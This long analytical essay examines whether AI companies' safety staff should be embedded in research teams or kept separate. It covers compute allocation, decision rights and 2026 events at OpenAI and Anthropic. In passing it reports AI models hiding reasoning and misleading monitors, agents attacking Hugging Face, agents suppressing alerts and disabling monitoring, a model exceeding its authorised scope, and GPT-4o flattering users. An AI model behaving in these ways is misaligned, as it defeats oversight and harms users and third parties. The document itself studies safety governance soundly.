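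The interviewees still saw problems, but they had become careful about how they raised them. Kate (all names are pseudonyms) rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and offered to help them "make a better product". Ayesha knew she had to contact engineers, but not too often. Sam found that being loud about slowing a product down was "a risky thing to do".

Kate's approach seems sensible, and she chose it deliberately. But if she can only raise faults that make the product worse, she'll struggle to raise one that harms people who don't use it. She may also stop looking for such faults, and then she is no longer just being tactful, because her judgment has softened. The interviews took place at one point in time, so they can't show how often this happens.

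The burden of proof fell on the ethics staff. James, an intern at a company that made its money from users' attention, had to look for evidence that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature unrestricted than by restricting it. He saw no convincing evidence of this while he was there. He also had three bosses in three months, which suggests that a reorganization can temporarily weaken oversight whichever way it moves people.

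Working apart from product teams didn't seem to help ethics staff much either. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six answered, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Siva, a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team, told them that each team had its own standards. Embedding the ethics staff might at least have made them visible in these companies.

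Of the four main studies, this one is closest to the AI case, since the companies, deadlines and many of the job titles are similar. But it doesn't compare embedded and separate teams. Some interviewees belonged to dedicated responsible AI teams and others to groups that dealt with user safety or elections, and the researchers didn't report separate results for each kind of team. They contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The 25 who agreed may have been unusually frustrated or unusually free to talk.

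### Dissent inside AI companies in 2026

Many AI company employees objected to their companies' plans in 2026, which suggests that working at such a company doesn't reliably turn people into supporters of its plans. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn claim that nearly 400 of its employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown in advanced AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. The figure comes from people in a dispute with OpenAI, and the newspaper doesn't name the petition. It may be the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which dates from the same month, so treating the two as separate evidence risks counting the same signatures twice.

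Signing such a petition is also easier than criticizing a colleague's model. Ruth could sign because she thinks the whole industry should slow down, and the same week approve the launch her friends have worked on for months, without contradicting herself. If the researchers' figure is right, many employees disagreed with the pace of AI development, but the petition doesn't show whether they judged their own team's work strictly. July was also the month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so people may have been more worried then than in the spring.

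Mills (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that more than two dozen sources thought the gap between the power of AI and people's control over it was widening dangerously fast. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, some employees thought they could still fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Business Standard adds that some of the most advanced models had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them.

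Two dozen people are a small share of two large companies, and reporters working on a story about worried employees will naturally find some. It is also unclear from the accounts which teams these people worked in. Those who wanted to fix the problems could have been embedded staff who knew what was fixable or had grown used to the faults, or they could have worked in separate teams. The Straits Times reports that the three dismissed researchers worked on monitoring OpenAI's models, but not who managed the researchers.

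Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that on November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the advance of the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them. Few people are closer to the training of OpenAI's models, so working close to them doesn't always make people less worried. But Pachocki is far too senior to depend on a launch manager's good opinion, as an embedded researcher might. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol five days before his statement, so his concern about more powerful systems didn't mean he opposed every release. Exame also reports that OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that might delay launches, and that Anthropic said it had postponed a stage of pretraining to strengthen security.

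It would help to know how many of the petition's signatories were embedded safety staff and how many worked in a separate team. But even if 15 percent of the embedded staff and 45 percent of the separate staff had signed, that difference could appear without anyone having changed their mind, though critics of embedding would probably say it had made people complacent.

### Who is left to ask

People who disagree with a company are more likely to leave it, so those who stay will look more agreeable whether safety staff are embedded or separate. Dave, one of the ethics staff in the study by Ali and colleagues, left a company where he had started the work on AI ethics after realizing that if a problem appeared close to a launch, he would have to be the whistleblower, without protection. His departure left the company with one fewer critic, though he hadn't become any less critical.

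Staff departures could easily mislead a study of this question, as OpenAI's in 2024 show. By August nearly half of the AGI safety staff had left, by Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate, and OpenAI had moved the rest of the Superalignment team into other research teams. Someone who surveyed the safety staff in January and again in September might have found them less worried and attributed the change to their new teams. But the change could have come entirely from more worried people leaving, or the new teams could have persuaded some of those who stayed. The researcher couldn't distinguish these explanations without following individuals.

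Even a small difference in how quickly people leave adds up. Suppose 40 percent of a group are worried about the company's plans, nobody changes their mind, and the company hires no replacements. If 25 percent of the worried people and 10 percent of the others leave each year, worried people will make up about 32 percent of the group after two years.

Transfers inside a company can also create a difference between embedded and separate researchers. For example, a company might have 50 researchers in each group, with 20 worried people in each. Suppose ten of the worried embedded researchers find their teams uncomfortable and move to the separate organization, while ten unworried people move the other way because they would rather build things. Now 20 percent of the embedded staff are worried, compared with 60 percent of the separate staff. A comparison of the two groups would then strongly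 suggest that embedding softens judgment, even though no one's views have changed.

Selection can also hide a real effect. If embedding made most people more lenient, but the few who resisted that change left and wrote angry articles, the public might conclude that embedded researchers are unusually outspoken. People studying this question should therefore record each departure as an outcome and explain it, because excluding those who left would remove the most important evidence.

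### A study that could settle the matter

An AI company's launch reviews, message archives and fault-tracking software already contain much of the information needed for a proper test. Researchers could record every objection by safety staff for a year before and a year after a reorganization, counting as an objection any written, dated claim that a method, training run or release has a fault serious enough to change the plan. For each one, they would note how long before the planned launch it came, and whether the company fixed the fault, delayed the model, rejected the objection with reasons or ignored it. People who don't know which team an objection came from would rate its seriousness, which avoids the problem with the military's raters.

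The study would follow individuals as they moved or left, and compare the company with one that hadn't reorganized. This is called a difference-in-differences design. It subtracts the change at the second company, B, from the change at the first, A, so that trends affecting the whole industry cancel out. Suppose company A embeds its safety staff and company B leaves them where they are, with these invented results:

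| | A before | A after | B before | B after | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objections per model | 40 | 24 | 38 | 34 | −12 |
| Typical time before launch | 2 weeks | 5 weeks | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | +2 weeks |
| Share of later-confirmed faults that someone had objected to | 50% | 40% | 48% | 52% | −14 points |

Embedding would then have produced earlier objections, as its supporters expect, but fewer of them. The last row is the most important because objections can also become rarer when embedded staff fix faults before anyone needs to complain. In that case, the faults found after release shouldn't be ones that nobody raised. In this example they more often are, so the staff have probably become less vigilant or less willing to speak up.

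OpenAI's merger of July 2026 would be a poor natural test, even using Anthropic as the comparison. The Hugging Face attack came in the same month and would have made OpenAI's staff more alert whatever team they were on. OpenAI also later trained more capable models, which gave people more to object to. Anthropic changed too, giving METR's staff employee-like access in October and tightening its rules for evaluations by November. Companies also tend to reorganize when something is going wrong, so matters may improve or get worse afterward for reasons unrelated to the new structure.

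What people write down would also change. An embedded researcher can point out a fault in person without leaving a record, while someone in a separate organization has to send a message. The count of written objections would then make embedded staff look timid even if they objected more often. The October dismissals and California's lawsuit might have biased the count the other way by making every safety researcher at OpenAI more careful about what she put in writing. Interviews could recover some of the spoken objections, though people tend to remember the ones that proved right.

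Even without these problems, two companies provide only one comparison, and an event at either could explain the result. A stronger study could randomly assign 40 safety researchers at a single company, 20 to capabilities teams and 20 to a separate safety organization, then swap the groups after a year to compare each researcher's judgment in both settings. Random assignment would keep researchers' views from influencing where they work, at least until someone quit or asked to move.

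The company could also insert known faults into copies of its models and training code and count how many each group found. If each of the 40 people examined ten copies with one fault in each, and the separate group found 50 percent of the faults and the embedded group found 40 percent, the gap would be about two standard errors, barely enough to distinguish it from chance. The true uncertainty would be larger because each person's ten results would be correlated. A company would need more researchers or more faults for a clearer result, and few companies have enough safety staff to randomly assign even 40 of them.

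Planted faults would test only whether researchers notice them, so the company would have to record separately whether they reported what they noticed, and how strongly. The researchers would soon learn that some faults were tests, and might look harder than they normally do before a launch. The planners could plant only faults they had already thought of. They would also have to keep the answers secret from both groups for two years, even though people at the company change teams every few months.

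## Whether a separate team gets the information, computing power and attention it needs

A separate safety team can judge every model strictly and still change nothing if it has too few chips to test its ideas, sees models too late, or sends its reports to people who don't read them. Critics consider this the main weakness of separation, because the team has to ask busy people for chips and information, and they can refuse.

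### A promise of 20 percent

The critics' best-known example is OpenAI's Superalignment team. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, over the next four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything close to that.

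According to these sources, the team got its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

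The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. At 5 units a year, it would have owed the team about 4 by May 2024, when it dissolved the team. If it planned to deliver 1 unit a year for three years and 17 in the fourth, it would have owed less than one. Under that schedule, nobody could have shown until 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise.

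The amount was also fixed, although OpenAI was growing. If the company's yearly supply had started at 100 units and doubled annually, the team's share would have shrunk to 2.5 percent by the fourth year (20 of 800), even if it had received 20 units every year.

When Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, left OpenAI, he wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". He had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research, but he had long disagreed with its leaders about priorities, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Fortune reported that he still urged his colleagues to "'ship' the cultural change that's needed".

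Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep improving "to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future models safe. They also called for "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". This resembles the argument for embedding safety researchers, and it suggests that OpenAI's leaders had come to value a different kind of safety work from what Superalignment did.

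Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their equity. At the time, OpenAI's separation agreements let it take back the vested equity of former employees who criticized it, though Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it. The sources agree with what Leike said under his own name, so their account of the chips is probably right. It is harder to tell whether executives treated the team worse than other teams. Chips were scarce, and if most teams' flex requests failed too, the refusals are clearer evidence of a broken promise than of hostility to safety.

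The sources disagreed about when the chip shortage started. Five said it got worse after the board briefly fired Altman in November 2023, a decision Sutskever had voted for. Sutskever played no part in the team's work after that, and the sources considered him the only member with enough standing to win an argument over chips. One source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If the five are right, the team's budget depended on one person's standing with his colleagues, but if the other source is right, even Sutskever, a co-founder in senior management, couldn't get the chips.

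Neither version shows that embedding would have worked better. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. A post-training team with a launch in two weeks would have had little reason to support those ideas either.

### Simulating an independent authority

Superalignment lasted only ten months, so it can't show what happens to an independent safety body over decades. Researchers at MIT, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, simulated such a body for NASA. The Columbia accident board had recommended an independent technical authority, and NASA's Office of the Chief Engineer asked the researchers to analyze the risks of NASA's plan for one. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes the method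 and results.

System dynamics simulates how things such as experienced staff or unsolved problems accumulate or drain away, mainly through feedback loops and delays. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change. For example, successful shuttle launches raise managers' expectations, which increase the pressure to launch more often. A balancing loop counteracts a change, as when a growing pile of problems leads staff to investigate faster. Delays make the loops hard to see. After a cut to safety work, an accident may not happen for years, so managers conclude that the cut did no harm and make another.

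The researchers built nine models, tested each separately, and then connected them. They drew on NASA's plan for the authority, accident reports, and interviews with current and former employees. One model represented the authority, and others covered factors such as the launch rate, the aging of the shuttles, the skills of safety staff, their funding, and how successful managers thought the program was. The researchers ran the combined simulation 200 times over 1,000 simulated months, randomly varying the numbers that described the authority by up to 30 percent in either direction.

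In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority quickly became highly effective and kept risk low for a long time. But its effectiveness slowly declined because success made people complacent. The quality of safety analyses fell, and managers moved resources to matters that seemed more urgent.

In the other runs, the authority rose just as fast and then collapsed. Once its credibility fell far enough, serious incidents and accidents became frequent. Managers then spent more on safety, but people mostly ignored the authority by then, so the money did little good. Overwhelmed staff granted many waivers to keep the shuttles flying. The *ESMD Final Report*, from a later project by the same MIT laboratory, attributes the collapses to combinations of weaknesses such as too few resources and no power over operational decisions.

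Overwork played a large part. Suppose, for illustration, that the authority can properly investigate 20 problems a month and 22 arrive, so the backlog grows by 2 a month. If the staff hurry, they can close 24 a month, but if a quarter of those solutions fail, 6 problems come back. Then 28 problems arrive and 24 leave, so the backlog grows by 4 a month instead of 2. Dulac and colleagues see the bottleneck as a reason to let more people make technical decisions. At an AI company, that would mean leaving some fixes to embedded staff so that the separate team has time for the hard cases.

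They also found that the authority was not fully independent. Its senior engineers, the "technical warrant holders", had their own managers and budget, which protected them from schedule pressure. But these engineers relied on "trusted agents" who also worked on the shuttle projects, and on safety analyses by employees outside the authority. A safety organization at an AI company would have the same weakness if it had its own budget but relied on the post-training team to run its tests.

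The three-quarters figure depends on the researchers' starting values and on the 30 percent range, so it doesn't forecast how often such authorities succeed. The simulation can only work out the consequences of what the researchers believed about organizations. The *ESMD Final Report* explains that they inserted the accident that strikes the successful authority late in the simulation, so that isn't a finding either. The simulation is more useful for showing how an authority can lose its influence without anyone deciding to weaken it.

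For that later project, on the development of new spacecraft, the researchers interviewed 44 NASA employees and simulated several management choices. In the simulations, enforcing an overly aggressive schedule changed the completion time by less than 2 percent but greatly reduced safety. Giving safety staff more influence and power greatly improved safety and required slightly more money and time. Putting respected leaders in charge of safety work also helped a great deal and cost almost nothing, but that scenario kept them there throughout development, while Sutskever was with Superalignment for about four months.

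### Paperwork and influence

A safety unit can also keep its budget and staff but spend its time on the wrong things. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish the activities organizations carry out to manage safety from the prevention of injury. They argue that these activities are mainly a performance, which may or may not make anyone safer. For example, a signed form showing that a team discussed a hazard is part of the performance, whereas a guard on a dangerous machine prevents injuries.

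Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, followed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals for six months, interviewing them monthly and observing them at work for more than 240 hours. The professionals mostly did administrative work, demonstrated the organization's safety to others, and maintained relationships. The researchers found no work directed at reducing risks to workers. The professionals often couldn't say what a task was for, and when their advice conflicted with line managers' objectives, the objectives took priority. The sample is small, but the researchers observed the work directly as well as interviewing people about it.

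Managers' expectations explain some of this. *Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2017) identified 25 factors that shape a safety professional's role, and *A qualitative survey of factors shaping the role of a safety professional* (Van Wassenhove, Foussard and colleagues, 2022) built on it. According to the Safety and Health Innovation Network's *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026), the 2022 survey found that regulation made managers keener to demonstrate compliance, so safety professionals spent their effort on demonstrating it. The Network's review also cites research showing that managers regularly ask safety staff about technical details but rarely consult them on strategic decisions, such as which machine to buy.

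An AI company could make the same mistake. If the head of research asks the safety organization to test each finished model but never asks it about a new training method, the organization will get good at testing finished models. It will write long reports, and a longer report will look like better safety work even if no model changes because of it.

Some safety professionals do gain influence. The Safety and Health Innovation Network describes Daudigeos's study of a large French construction company, where safety staff got into purchasing and design meetings by making allies in important departments. They presented proposals in financial, legal or moral terms depending on the audience, and controlled how information about accidents reached managers. In Australian research by Madigan and colleagues, managers thought a reasoned case backed by evidence was the most effective approach and citing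 rules was among the least effective. Safety professionals also had a low opinion of citing rules, but still did it often.

Rules may still matter in the background. The review also cites Hale and Booth, who wrote that a 1974 British law gave safety staff "a legal hook on which to hang their advisory role". Employees at an energy company interviewed for *Benefactor or burden* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2018) felt a conflict between relying on relationships and relying on formal authority. They believed that forcing a manager to comply would make him less willing to listen later.

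This research only partly supports the critics of separation. The professionals that Provan and colleagues observed were closely aligned with line management, so distance from management can't fully explain their paperwork. RMIT University's *The role of the health and safety professional in the construction industry* may point to a better answer. It describes a project that compares safety staff who join a project team and report to its manager with staff who advise several teams and report to a senior safety professional. This closely resembles the choice between embedded and separate safety staff at an AI company, although the hazards on building sites are better known.

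### Late checkpoints and short tests

Late access does the most damage when a company also releases models more often, because evaluators need time to get a model's best performance. Suppose a model's full ability at some dangerous task is 60 points, the alarm threshold is 50, and the evaluators measure 60 − 30e^(−d/10) points after *d* working days. The measured score starts at 30 and rises toward 60, more slowly each day.

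| Working days of testing | Measured score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | No alarm |
| 10 | 49 | No alarm |
| 20 | 56 | Alarm |
| 30 | 59 | Alarm |

Suppose a team has 240 working days a year and tests models one at a time. If the company releases 12 models a year, the team can spend 20 days on each and will report that a model scores above the threshold. If the company releases 24, the team has 10 days for each and will report that the same model scores just under it. Nobody has cut the team's budget, changed the threshold or lied, and the company will sincerely say that it tested the model.

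A company could compensate by lowering the alarm threshold when a test is short. If evaluators always start by measuring half of a model's full ability and improve at the same rate for every model, a model whose full ability is exactly 50 would score about 35 after five days, so the threshold for a five-day test should be 35 instead of 50. But nobody knows in advance how quickly evaluators will improve on a new model. The company would have to estimate the rate from a few long tests on earlier models, and the estimate could be wrong because a new model might respond to tools that the evaluators haven't built yet.

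Early access to checkpoints helps evaluators more than extra days at the end. Evaluators who have practiced on a checkpoint for a month can start testing the final version with working tools and a good idea of where the model is dangerous, so they need only a few days to check what has changed. But if the capabilities team does another round of post-training in the last week, those few days may not be enough, because it can change behavior the evaluators had already checked.

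A separate team may also depend on the training teams for its tools. To run a test, it needs a working copy of the model, software that lets the model use a browser or write programs, and sometimes the training records. Suppose the team officially has ten days but must make three requests in sequence, each taking two days because the engineers are preparing the launch. It has four days left for testing, and in the example above it would measure about 40 points. This can happen without any hostility if the engineers answer requests in their own manager's order of priority.

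An embedded researcher avoids most of these waits, but if her manager needs her for the launch, she may have no more time for testing than the separate team does.

### Rules a company could write down

Supporters of separation answer that separation itself does not cause these problems. They argue that a company can set a written computing budget for a team without chips, and a written rule on when a team that sees models late gets access.

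Superalignment's experience shows that the compute rule would have to specify a percentage of a stated total, such as the chip-hours the company uses for research and training, and a period, such as each quarter. Measuring against current use would keep the team's share from shrinking as the company grows. If the team couldn't use its full allotment in one quarter, it could lend the chips to others and reclaim them later, so expensive hardware wouldn't sit idle. An executive who refused the team something it was entitled to would have to explain why in writing.

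The company could automatically give the safety organization every checkpoint as soon as the training software saves it. It could count testing days from when the evaluators have a working copy, not from when someone announces that the model is ready. The safety organization could employ its own engineers to maintain its testing tools, and the company could require the teams that train models to respond to the safety organization's findings within a fixed time.

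OpenAI published its promise of computing power, but the promise had no schedule and no agreed way of measuring the amount, so it was hard to enforce even inside the company. A precise rule would have let the team show after one quarter that it was short of chips. The executives who wrote the rule could still have changed it, but they would have had to do so openly instead of refusing one request at a time.

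They would probably be most tempted to do so after a long period without accidents, as in the successful runs of the NASA simulation and as Woods expected of safety offices. A company should therefore make the rules harder to weaken than an ordinary budget is to cut, for example by requiring the board to approve any reduction.

Written rules can also encourage the paperwork that safety researchers in other industries complain about. A company may deliver every checkpoint on time and record the delivery while nobody with authority reads the results. It can require an executive to reply to a finding without getting her to take it seriously. This is the best remaining argument for embedding, because a researcher who is in the room when the team chooses a scoring rule can raise concerns directly instead of relying on someone to read her report.

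### What outsiders would need to see

Outsiders can't observe whether executives listen, but a company could publish facts that make it easier to tell.

| What the company could publish | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chip-hours the safety organization used each quarter | Whether it received what the company promised | The company may count ordinary product testing as safety work |
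| Share of compute requests refused, for safety and other teams | Whether executives treat safety differently | A team may stop asking once it expects a refusal |
| Working days between a usable copy of the final model and its release | How long evaluators had to test what customers got | The company may count days spent on an early checkpoint |
| Number of open investigations, with their age | Whether the safety organization can keep up | Staff may close cases too quickly |
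| Share of serious findings the company acted on before release | Whether the findings changed anything | Staff may report only what managers are likely to accept |

If OpenAI had published how often it refused each team's flex requests, readers could have judged whether Superalignment was unlucky or disfavored. A company may worry that disclosing its total computing power would reveal its plans to rivals, but it could publish percentages without the total.

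Dulac and colleagues looked for early indicators of trouble. The number of waivers rose only after risk had started to climb quickly, too late to be a good warning. The number of problems under investigation rose along with the risk. They also thought one of the most promising indicators was whether the authority could keep recruiting the best people, since employees know which jobs carry prestige. An AI company could report how many experienced researchers asked to join its safety organization and how many left, though a famous new head could attract applicants before the organization had any influence.

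The share of a safety organization's findings that the company acts on is the most direct measure of the attention it gets, but also the easiest to distort. Suppose the organization reports 40 findings in a year and the company acts on 38 of them, or 95 percent. If those 38 each took an afternoon to fix, and fixing the other two would have delayed a launch by a month, the company acted only when the fix was quick. To make the measure informative, the company would have to report separately on findings that would have delayed a release and explain what it did about each one.

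## Who can stop a training run or a release, and what happens to those who object

A safety finding can delay a launch only if somebody has the authority to order the delay. Some people therefore consider the organization chart a distraction and think safety depends on who can stop a training run or release and whether staff can object without losing their jobs. The probability model of having both groups partly supports this view, since making the executive more responsive stopped more hazards than adding a second safety group. If they are right, a company with willing leaders will stop a dangerous AI model even if its safety staff report to researchers, while a separate safety organization without that authority will be unable to prevent a bad launch.

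### Decision rights at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model has High capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical capability if it could open new ones. Under the framework, a High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model also needs them during development, including training.

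Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, whose members lead OpenAI's safety work, examines the safeguards and can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections. "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. In the first version, from 2023, "leadership" meant the chief executive or someone he chose.

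The advisory group can therefore influence the decision but not make it. If all its members want another month of testing and Sam Altman disagrees, the model ships unless the board committee intervenes. The committee formally has that power. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's own thresholds for release. But the committee's members are directors with other jobs (Zico Kolter, who chaired it at the time, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University), and they can halt a release only if they hear about it in time.

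Florida alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for one week and that Sam Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The state also alleges that the Preparedness team later admitted the testing had been "squeezed". These claims are untested. If they are true, OpenAI had a team specializing in catastrophic risks and staff who asked for more time, but the launch went ahead because the decision was Altman's.

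The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and must announce the adjustment. NASA's shuttle program could similarly waive its own requirements. OpenAI's conditions are stricter than a signed waiver, but the people who judge whether OpenAI has met them also want to keep up with the rival.

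These rules may soon change. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), but by August it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to use inside the company and another before it reaches customers. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These help cautious staff because the people who want to proceed have to make the argument.

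OpenAI was less clear about who judges these arguments. It wrote in its November post that determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which could mean that the group sees every important decision or only those that managers choose to bring to it. In the second case, a researcher's objection might never reach the group.

### Decision rights at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company must do as its models become more dangerous. It created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee whose job is to make sure the company follows the policy. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions, the officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. The officer was also responsible for approving training and deployment decisions and for telling the board about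 serious breaches. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so some of these details may have changed.

Anthropic needed its Responsible Scaling Officer's approval, a power that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. But the officer's independence is questionable. Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who oversees technical research, took the post in October 2024, and his predecessor was also a co-founder with a senior technical job. The person who can block a launch may therefore have spent the previous year working toward it. Such an executive understands the model better than almost anyone and has more standing than any hired safety officer, but has the same conflict of interest as a launch manager.

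The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and required a way to reach the board if the problem was the officer's own conduct. Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. The board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors and has no financial stake in the company.

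| | OpenAI, 2025 framework | Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group | The teams that test the models and safeguards, with outside experts |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What the board can do | Its safety committee can halt a release | It approves changes to the policy and hears about serious breaches |
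| Whether a safety officer must agree | No | Yes, but the officer may also run research |

Neither company gave a veto to anyone whose only job was safety. OpenAI's board committee comes closest, since it is independent of the chief executive, but it is removed from the day-to-day work.

### An update that felt wrong

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, their anger, and sometimes their impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

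In a post on May 2, OpenAI explained how the update had passed its checks. It did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users who got the new version with everyone else's. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for flattery, so they had no measurements to support their impression. The company relied on the test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

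The testers had access to the model before the launch and raised concerns, and the people in charge heard them. The launch failed because no rule let testers' impressions outweigh a good A/B result, not because of distance from the work or fear of speaking up. The case therefore supports the people who emphasize decision rights.

OpenAI thought that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Supporters of embedding can argue that a safety researcher on the team that chose the new signal might have asked what people give a thumbs-up to, and could have prevented the flattery more easily than someone with a veto in the final week before release.

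OpenAI then said it would explicitly approve the model's behavior before each launch and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block one. It committed to doing this even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' judgments, and even if the A/B tests looked good. The new rule gives testers' concerns some formal weight, but somebody still has to decide whether a concern is serious enough to block a launch.

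### The pause in August 2026

A few weeks after OpenAI moved its safety teams under a research executive, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The company had preliminary evidence that Astra, its next model, might have Critical capability in cyberattacks, and its agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before.

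Mia Glaese, whose job combines research and safety, told reporters that staff would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). Critics of the merger had worried about combining those two responsibilities, but in August she accepted what the company called significant costs and delays to its research.

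But the 2025 framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model. OpenAI would have had to do something like the pause however it organized its safety staff, unless it ignored its own rules or decided that Astra was less capable than the evidence suggested. The pause is therefore better evidence for setting a threshold in advance than for merging safety with research. People still had to enforce the rule, however, and Glaese's organization could have argued about the evidence for months.

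OpenAI also gave more people the power to stop work. A system monitors models as they use tools and sends worrying cases to automated investigators. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, safety, security and research teams get an alert. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so work can stop before anyone has shown that something is wrong.

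How much harmless work such a rule stops depends on how quickly people can clear false alerts. If there were 40 critical alerts a week, all false, and staff cleared nine in ten within half an hour, the rule would still stop four harmless pieces of work each week. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the model use it covers. When the company is in a hurry, the teams might clear alerts a little too easily.

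Whoever has the right to pause also has to learn of a hazard before they can act on it. The Associated Press reports that, according to California's attorney general, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI has since confirmed that it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. On September 25 it had also announced a pause in training its most capable models. That pause ended on October 1, according to Headwaters Wire's account of California's complaint, *California sues OpenAI,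 alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

GPT-4o and Astra both had good commercial prospects but behaved in ways that caused concern. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2025 and apologized, but it held Astra back in 2026, consistent with the process it had adopted after GPT-4o. Astra's fault was more serious, though, because a model that exceeds its authority can attack other people's computers, while a flattering one mostly gives bad advice.

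GPT-5.6 is a better comparison. OpenAI launched it in July 2026, just before the merger, despite the misaligned behavior it had reported. Both the merger and the Hugging Face attack came between that launch and the withheld release. The attack is a much more obvious explanation for OpenAI withholding the release than the decision to put safety under research.

The delay was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1. Going seven weeks without a new flagship model is expensive for a company preparing to sell shares, but it is not the same as abandoning a line of research or refusing to train a larger model.

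### Stopping while everyone is watching

The Hugging Face attack had given OpenAI many reasons to be careful by September. State attorneys general were demanding more transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and California subpoenaed the company on September 30. OpenAI said in August that its new measures were not solely a response to the breach but part of a wider tightening of standards as its models became more capable (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). That is plausible, since the evidence about Astra's abilities would have been alarming even without the attack, but the public can't tell how much each cause contributed.

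The pauses are weak evidence about whether OpenAI's new arrangement is sound, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely to be sound or unsound. After a scandal this large, a company with a sound arrangement might pause 90 percent of the time, and one with an unsound arrangement 70 percent, because its leaders also fear lawsuits and losing customers. A pause would then raise the chance that the arrangement is sound only from 50 to 56 percent (0.9/1.6). In a quiet year the figures might be 60 and 10 percent, and the same pause would raise that chance to 86 percent (0.6/0.7).

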